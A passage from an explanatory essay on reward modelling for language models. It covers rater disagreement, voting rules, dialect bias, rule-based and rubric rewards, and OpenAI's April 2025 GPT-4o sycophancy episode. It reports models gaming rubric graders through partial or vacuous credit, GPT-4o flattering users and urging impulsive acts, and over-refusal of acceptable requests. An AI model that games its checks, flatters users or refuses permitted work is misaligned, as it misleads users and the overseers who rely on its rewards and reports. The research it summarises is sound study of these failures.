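All these figures are low, and White women and Asian women each agreed more with raters outside their own group than with raters in it. White men stood out most clearly as a group because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for all raters. Only this result and the high agreement between Latine women and other raters remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

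Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together and found little clear effect of race once they held other traits constant. The combination of race and gender mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely. A developer who balanced a rater pool by race alone could therefore miss some of the largest differences.

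The majority also differed from Google's safety experts on 34 per cent of the conversations. In most of these, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". This doesn't show that the majority was wrong, since the experts also write the guidelines that define safety for the company.

### What one fitted reward does with a split

A reward model trained on comparisons loses similar information. Suppose reply A contains a joke and reply B is the same answer without it. For 60 per cent of raters the joke makes A slightly better, by 1 point. The other 40 per cent find it deeply offensive, and for them A is worse by 10 points. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it the higher reward by

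ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The average effect of choosing A over B is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4.

The fitted reward would be the same if the offended raters minded a hundred times as much, because they would still make the same choices.

Averaging across raters assumes that one person's offence and another's amusement can be measured on a common scale, which many economists doubt. But someone who rejects the average may still want to know that 40 per cent of readers took serious offence, which the comparisons don't record.

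*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward fitted to their choices trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most customers and badly harms the few who need the money.

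Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair among three or more replies equally often, the fitted reward ranks the replies by their Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate gets one point for every rival a voter ranks below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. A candidate's total is therefore the number of head-to-head choices it would win across all voters, which is the information that comparison labels contain.

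If we add a vague reply C, which everyone finds slightly worse than B, the majority ranks the replies A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. Per 100 raters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. In the fitted rewards below, B is set to zero.

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the joke | +1 | −10 | −3.4 | 60% | −0.31 |
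| B, without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| C, vague | −1 | −1 | −1 | 20% | −1.55 |

B now has the highest reward, although 60 per cent of raters still prefer A to B. With C included, the minority can show that A is their last choice, not just their second. This is only a crude measure of how much they mind A, which still scores well above C even though A's average value is far lower. Whoever chooses which replies to show raters can therefore change the order of A and B without changing anyone's opinion.

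Raters can change it too, by answering dishonestly. If the 60 per cent who like the joke pretend to prefer C to B, the share of comparisons that B wins falls from 70 to 40 per cent and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to answer dishonestly is a known weakness of Borda counts.

Hidden context does little harm if it only adds the same kind of random error to every reply, since that error averages out. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always rank replies by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The average isn't always the better guide either, because it gives great weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

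### Who the raters were

Published surveys of raters cover only a few projects and small numbers of people. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI recruited raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino, and two thirds were under 40. Two raters chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time in the training data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. (The much lower agreement in the 2019 experiments came from questions with four options.)

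About 40 contractors supplied the judgements for InstructGPT, as OpenAI reports in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time.

An agreement rate of this size can arise in different ways. Every question might split raters 84 to 16, which would look like random error. Or raters might be unanimous on 45 per cent of questions and evenly divided on the rest, which would look like a real conflict over certain topics. Both projects usually collected one label per comparison, so most of their data can't show which questions divided people.

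OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge. This screening could narrow the range of opinion, but a second set of contractors who had not taken the test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened contractors did, at 77.3 per cent. Reward models also predicted the choices of raters outside their training data almost as well as those of raters inside it (69.6 per cent accuracy against 72.4 per cent), so they had not merely memorised the tastes of a few individuals. Because both sets of contractors came from the same suppliers, this comparison is weak evidence about people who would never take such a job.

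The InstructGPT researchers don't claim that they, their contractors or their customers are the right source of preferences. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that group. In the example with the joke, any weight above 1.5 for each offended rater would give B the higher reward. Somebody would still have to decide which texts affect which group and how much to raise the weight.

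### Reward models and African American English

Bias against a dialect can enter a reward through the raters, as it did with toxicity labels, or because the training data contain little text in that dialect. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues looked for such bias in 17 open reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from a standard test of reward models and used a program to translate the prompts and responses into African American English. The program changes grammar and spelling using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

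Every model picked the better response less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favored a response that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored the original responses higher than their translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They gave higher scores to responses in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English.

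The translations may exaggerate the bias. Students who spoke the dialect had rated the program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty could be for unnatural wording rather than dialect. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly from social media, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher and two showed no significant difference. This result is also inconclusive, because the pairs had no prompts, unlike the text the models normally score.

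*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty for African American English. Every reward model it tested favoured mainstream English on some topics and African American English on others. Words found only in the dialect scored higher in isolation than words found only in mainstream English. A developer therefore couldn't remove the bias by adding a fixed bonus for dialect.

The loss of accuracy is the clearest harm, because a user's dialect shouldn't affect whether a chatbot gives out a PIN. It is less clear which dialect the chatbot should write in. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that didn't.

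### A distribution in place of a score

A reward model can account for disagreement by estimating the distribution of scores that different raters would give a reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the other assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

They tested both models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which standard the rater had applied. The bell-curve model attributed 11 per cent of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 23 per cent on the harmlessness data alone and 47 per cent on both, so it had detected the conflict between the two standards.

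The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. For the version with fixed scores, the rate was 32.1 per cent when replies were ranked by the average of their estimated scores, but 13.4 per cent when they were ranked by the lowest 1 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was then 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

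Scoring replies by a low percentile of their ratings protects the people offended by the joke, but it nearly gives any small group a veto. If 2 per cent of raters hate a reply, the lowest 1 per cent of its ratings are as bad as those of a reply everyone hates. On a divisive political question, an evasive answer would tend to score higher than every informative one.

Comparisons also provide weak evidence about the shape of the distribution. With bell curves, the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined spread. Multiplying both by ten doesn't change the prediction. Bell curves are symmetrical, so a model that fits the 60 per cent win rate must give A the higher mean, however much the minority suffers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that an earlier bell-curve method performed about as well as Bradley–Terry,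 and adds rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" to the comparisons. Existing datasets lack these labels, so it gets them from other reward models or language models, and the labels may reflect those models' biases.

### A reward for each person

A developer can also stop pooling and fit a separate reward for each rater. Few people answer enough questions for that, so current methods share most of the learning. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits K basic rewards for everyone and a set of weights for each rater n:

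r_n(x, y) = w_n1 V₁(x, y) + … + w_nK V_K(x, y)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. One basic reward might track brevity and another politeness, though nobody specifies this in advance. For a new user, the developer only needs to estimate K weights. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) estimates them from a few questions.

A separate reward for each user would clearly work better for the joke, since the model could tell it only to users who like it. But it is hard to predict which users will. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs responses of equal general quality, only one of which suits a particular user's needs, and leading reward models struggled to pick that one.

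*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual raters did better for people who agreed with others, and that more answers from the same person brought no significant improvement. People with unusual opinions, whom a pooled reward already serves badly, thus gain the least from these models. Using demographic groups instead looks no more promising, because White women agreed little among themselves in DICES, as did Asian women.

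Even a reward that accurately reflects one user's preferences could favor replies that agree with whatever that user believes. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that reward models should also score how a system handles disagreement, so that the system changes its answer only when the user offers new evidence or a new argument. Some replies also affect people other than the user. For example, someone who enjoys an insulting joke may post it where the people it insults will read it.

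### Choosing a voting rule

When one text has to serve everyone, a developer has to pool the raters' preferences, but can choose the rule instead of getting a Borda count by default. The rules can disagree even when there are only three replies. Here, majority rule selects A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40, while the Borda count selects B. A rule that protects whoever is worst off also selects B, because nobody rates it below zero.

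Under majority rule, adding C could not have changed whether A beat B. The rule for the worst off would prevent the harm to the low-income students, but applying it requires knowing how much each person minds, which can't be learned from comparisons. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one voter a dictator.

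*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which the make-up of the rater pool, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement each affected how a trained model behaved. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* follows its personal rewards with a democratic filter and a jury that can change over time, though so far only as a proof of concept.

*Hidden Consensus* also objects that a method can account for diverse raters and still target a single answer, even where several were acceptable. If half of readers want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one, a fair vote still leaves half without the answer they wanted. A model that sometimes gives each kind of answer, or first asks which the reader prefers, might suit both groups.

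### Whether every preference should count

All these methods take raters' choices as given. Suppose one rater marks down a reply because its African American English sounds ignorant to them, and another because the reply makes light of lynching. Every rule above would count the two preferences equally. The economist John Harsanyi, who wanted society to maximise average utility, thought that preferences based on malice or envy should not count towards it. A comparison label doesn't include the rater's reason, so a developer cannot apply a test like Harsanyi's to it.

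Even DICES, a dataset built to preserve disagreement, excludes some raters. The researchers flagged raters who worked unusually fast, kept repeating one answer or, according to Homan and colleagues, disagreed with others unusually often. They inspected each case by hand before removing anyone. Both Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that they cannot reliably separate sincere differences from mistakes.

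In a deliberation, participants would discuss what a chatbot should do and why, and raters or a model would then apply their conclusions. A person who dislikes a dialect would have to defend that dislike to people who speak it. The InstructGPT paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Aroyo and colleagues similarly hope that raters and experts can work out together what counts as safe.

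This seems the right place to decide which objections deserve weight, because no formula can do it. But the problem of selecting raters becomes one of selecting participants, and confident speakers may dominate a discussion in a way they couldn't dominate a vote. General principles also leave hard cases open, since people who agree that a chatbot should never demean anyone may still split 60 to 40 over whether the joke does.

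## Written rules and rubrics scored by a model

People agree more readily about a specific rule than about a general principle. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions. Pairs of raters judged whether the chatbot had said anything harmful in a conversation, and their agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters also judged the same conversations against separate rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". When the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if it broke any of these rules, agreement was 0.53.

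Developers can build a reward on this result. They write down what a good reply contains and prompt a language model, called a grader model, to score responses against those criteria, instead of asking raters which reply they prefer.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 rules, which the researchers wrote after reading published work on harmful language and consulting an in-house legal expert. People still checked whether Sparrow followed the rules. Each rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had.

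The researchers used these records to train a rule reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke it. Including the rule's text helped. In a test of detecting whether a conversation had broken any rule, a classifier that saw the rules scored a random violation above a random clean conversation 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one trained on the same conversations without the rules.

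Sparrow's reward was the sum of two standardised scores, one for how much raters would like the reply and one for how well it followed the rules on average, plus small automatic rewards for valid and concise text. After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations.

When raters looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the rules covered. Like other rewards for single texts, the rules also couldn't measure patterns across many replies. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias, training raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

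### How OpenAI scored a refusal

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a grader model instead of human raters to check replies against written rules. Raters given vague instructions had relied on their own habits. For requests about self-harm, for example, some favoured replies with the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people in other countries.

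The method starts from a policy that assigns each request one of three kinds of reply: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal for someone at risk of self-harm, or a full answer. The researchers split the policy into 21 true-or-false propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". A grader model reads the request, the reply and a proposition, then outputs "yes" or "no". The reward uses the grader's probability of "yes", so a doubtful case can count as 0.6.

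Other rules combine the propositions to sort replies into classes. An ideal brief refusal contains an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and nothing else. Judgemental language makes a refusal unacceptable, and disallowed content puts a reply in the lowest class.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Your request is reprehensible." The grader might give probabilities of 0.95 for an apology, 0.99 for a refusal, 0.80 for judgemental language and 0.01 for disallowed content. In a simplified version with only three classes, the reply's weight in each class is

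ideal: 0.95 × 0.99 × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.186

unacceptable: 0.80 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.792

disallowed: 0.01

Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.188, 0.801 and 0.010. In one version of the method, Mu and colleagues set the weights of these classes by hand at 1, −1/3 and −1. The score is then

0.188 − 0.801/3 − 0.010 = −0.09.

If the model had left out the second sentence and the probability of judgemental language had been 0.02, the score would have been 0.95. A reply that supplied the code would score about −1.

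The total reward is the sum of this score and the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The example totals below use invented helpfulness scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Rule score | Total | Total with rule score × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 9.7 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.21 | −0.6 |
| Malicious code | 1.5 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −8.5 |

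The first total ranks the malicious code above the judgemental refusal, because the rule score is too small to outweigh the helpfulness score. Mu and colleagues therefore normally fitted the weights. A language model wrote four replies to each prompt, whose correct order followed from the policy. For each pair in which a should rank above b, the fitting procedure reduces

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)),

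where R is the total reward. This is zero only if a leads by at least 1. For the judgemental refusal and the code, it is 1 + 0.50 − 0.21, or 1.29. With only about 20 weights for each kind of reply, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Multiplying the hand-set weights by 10 also corrects the order, but it makes the model more cautious. A mid-sized model trained this way gave safe replies 98.6 per cent of the time and avoided refusing 87.7 per cent of acceptable requests. With fitted weights, the figures were 94.5 and 93.7 per cent.

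### The comparison with human feedback

The human-feedback baseline used safety ratings from people who had worked with OpenAI's policies for months. The rule-based version needed people to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. In the final test, OpenAI researchers judged replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Safe replies | Acceptable requests not refused |
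|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model has the best balance if the two kinds of error are equally bad. But on 790 unsafe requests from real users, Llama Guard classified 4.8 per cent of the rule-based model's replies as unsafe, compared with 1.2 per cent for the human baseline. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm could reasonably prefer the baseline.

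The first model trained on the human data refused every acceptable request in the test. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had barely learned that refusing could be wrong. The researchers added more such examples and retrained. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because they penalise any needless refusal the model produces.

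However, they depend heavily on the grader. The largest grader was right about 93.6 per cent of propositions on average and the smallest about 43.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy did not always improve with size. The second-smallest grader was right 94 per cent of the time about whether a reply stated that the model could not help, compared with 29 per cent for the next size up and 98 per cent for the largest. The largest grader was least reliable, at 83 per cent, on whether a reply gave a complete and accurate answer, which is much harder to check than whether it contains an apology and is what most users care about.

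### A checklist for every prompt

OpenAI's propositions describe how to refuse, so they can apply to thousands of requests. The contents of a good answer to a medical question depend on the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore gave each prompt its own rubric, or weighted checklist. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the grader finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

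r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented replies, one that briefly recommends the lower dose and explains why, and one that works through the formula and recommends all 780.

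| Criterion | Weight | Cautious reply | Full-dose reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | yes, correctly |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows how to reach 780, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | no | first half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Identifies severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | no | first half only |
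| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | yes | no |

The cautious reply, which applies the formula without showing the steps, scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. The full-dose reply scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A lenient grader that gave credit for the two half-met criteria would give the full-dose reply 0.51. If the cautious reply had left out the formula, it would have scored 0.49, and the lenient grader would have ranked the dangerous full-dose reply first.

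Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, usually from reference answers, and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The best rubric reward came from showing a grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, which worked better than a weighted sum over the criteria. It improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, compared with a grader that marked each reply from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

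The same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the replies in training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31 per cent gain may reflect a better fit to that grader. The science test has known answers, so it avoids this problem.

| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The reply alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
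| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the largest improvement. The rubric improved results further, and model-written rubrics worked as well as human-written ones when the model writing them was given a good answer.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary instructions in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a model write yes-or-no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100, for 130,000 user requests. A grader scored each reply 25 times per question, and they averaged the scores because single scores varied. They also ran code for questions that a program could check exactly, such as whether a reply contains a certain word. They used the weighted scores to choose the preferred reply in each pair, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these comparisons.

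Checklists were the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. They raised the share of FollowBench tasks on which the model met every constraint from 71.4 to 75.3 per cent, whereas training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, Skywork raised the win rate from 33.5 to 44.8 per cent, and checklists raised it only to 36.2. The paper's title is therefore too broad. Checklists were better at getting a model to follow detailed instructions, but they were poor at judging safety, where they picked the better reply 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.0 for Skywork.

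### Credit for criteria that a reply doesn't meet

As with other rewards, grader errors do more damage once a model trains on them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which a model had just begun to receive credit. Three leading models from different companies checked the same replies, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

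| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the original model's replies, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel on the original model's replies, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in the same way as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

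The researchers had a model classify 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit. In 36.0 per cent, the reply met only part of a criterion, like the full-dose reply that showed the calculation but didn't lower the dose. In 34.6 per cent, the grader treated something the reply only implied as if it were stated. The other 29.4 per cent were loose matches, such as a reply on the right topic that never made the required claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better grader makes these errors less common without removing their cause.

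Some replies get credit for their wording alone. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a grader gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found replies that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. In one of its training runs, all eight replies eventually got full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts. The model can't learn anything more from the rubric scores in such a group, because every reply's score equals the average.

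Graders can also have biases unrelated to the criteria. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward from an AI judge has that judge's blind spots. In a controlled experiment called CHERRL, researchers gave a grader known biases and detected when the model in training exploited them.

### What the checklist leaves out

Even a perfect grader would reward a reply only for what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this using the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it could see the rubric, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's replies on 78.4 per cent.

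The judges also rated each reply on five qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about truth or things to avoid carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, replies went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the first kind to meeting 42.5 per cent, but the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. The replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

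Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that included warnings about likely errors, but leaving out the warnings made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suspected that the models writing the rubrics could not predict which mistakes to warn about.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not show that the imbalance caused the decline, and they trained only one model in each configuration. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so human readers might tolerate long answers better than they did. But the loss of factual correctness would matter to any patient, even one who likes detailed answers.

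### Fixes tested in 2026

The simplest remedy is a better grader, but it has to be run on every reply. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training grader, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

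One way to discourage a model from gaming individual criteria is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to look well organised, then adds nothing to the score on steps that ignore that criterion. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same criteria at a given step, so their scores remain comparable.

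Several criteria may reward the same trick. If three criteria reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Randomly removing half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science. But the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a much better model than either method did at step 600. Random removal is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

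Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the panel also applied the rubric, so the signal does not detect losses in qualities that the rubric omits.

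Other fixes change the grading or the criteria:

- *OPD Before RL* had a grader quote the text that supported each credit and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. Scores fell.
- *MetaRubric* scores whether a reply covers and supports the required content, and revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training starts.
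- Viswanathan and colleagues found early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. They added one requirement to every checklist, which was to address the request directly, without excess material and in a suitable tone.

The last of these is the kind of general standard that specific rules were meant to replace. It may be needed to cover cases the specific rules miss, but it brings back the vagueness that made Sparrow's raters disagree. Its weight also matters. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) combines grader scores for qualities such as usefulness and consistency, and found that giving one score four times the weight of the others made training unstable and the final results worse.

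### Reading the rules and choosing them

The best argument for written rules is that people can read, dispute and change them. In its self-harm policy, for instance, OpenAI prefers replies that don't list specific resources. Someone who thinks a hotline number could save a life can find that rule and argue against it. If OpenAI agreed, it could change the proposition, refit the weights and train the model again. With a reward model built from comparisons, the same preference would be spread over thousands of labels, and people would have to redo many of them.

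This argument is much weaker for rubrics that models write. The medical collection from Gunjal and colleagues contains about 155,000 criteria. Hardly anyone will read them, although anyone can, so an incorrect dose in one criterion could go unnoticed as easily as an incorrect label.

The main objection is that no list can include everything people care about. A rater who finds a reply tedious can choose the other one without explaining why, and a reward model can learn from that choice. A rubric gives tedium no weight unless someone listed it. The fall in overall quality under a strong grader suggests that the problem is practical as well as philosophical. Mu and colleagues recommend rules for behaviour that is easy to define and human preferences for qualities that are not, such as the coherence of an essay. This division seems right, provided that people also compare the trained model's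 replies without a rubric.

Someone also has to choose the rules. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated about the policy, and their paper doesn't cover how to do so. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules themselves, with expert advice, and called for users and affected groups to take part in future. They warned that the method could enforce harmful rules just as easily, so they wanted the people affected to know which rules were in force and to share control over them.

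## Thumbs-up ratings as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally trained ChatGPT to flatter its users after adding their ratings of replies to the reward. The company's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update, of which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest judgement. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied,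 "That's incredibly powerful."

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How an added signal can change the winner

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

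User ratings contain information that other signals lack. A programmer who runs the model's code finds out whether it works, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) lists other reasons the ratings appeal to companies: they are free, satisfied users use the product more, and a model can adapt to each person's tastes. The same paper, published five months before OpenAI's update, found in simulations that training on user feedback could produce significantly more harmful behaviour.

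A user who asks for an opinion of their own business plan is in a different position from the programmer. They have a stake in the answer and often can't check it. Suppose, in an invented example, that the plan is weak. A frank reply scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.40 on a thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.50 and 0.90. The total reward is

r = main score + w × thumbs score.

The last column of the table gives the share of flattering replies in the target distribution at β = 0.1, if the base model writes the two replies equally often.

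| Weight w | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 73% |

The flattering reply has the higher total once w exceeds 0.6, although neither reply's score on either signal has changed. At w = 0.4, the frank reply still has the higher total, but the flattering reply is already more than five times as common as before.

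Several changes can also have this effect together even when none has it alone. Suppose w is 0.4 and another change in the same update adds 0.15 to the flattering reply's total. The frank reply leads by 0.10 with only the thumbs signal and by 0.15 with only the other change. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05.

The update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company calls this an "early assessment", writes that each change "may have" played a part, and thinks that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It gives no weights and does not describe a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have been the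 most direct test. Employees seem to have reached a firmer conclusion. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that they found training had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

But the new signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

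Memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make it worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 models at Meta by placing a description of the user directly before the user's message. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by 7 percentage points.

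### Tests that measured approval

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

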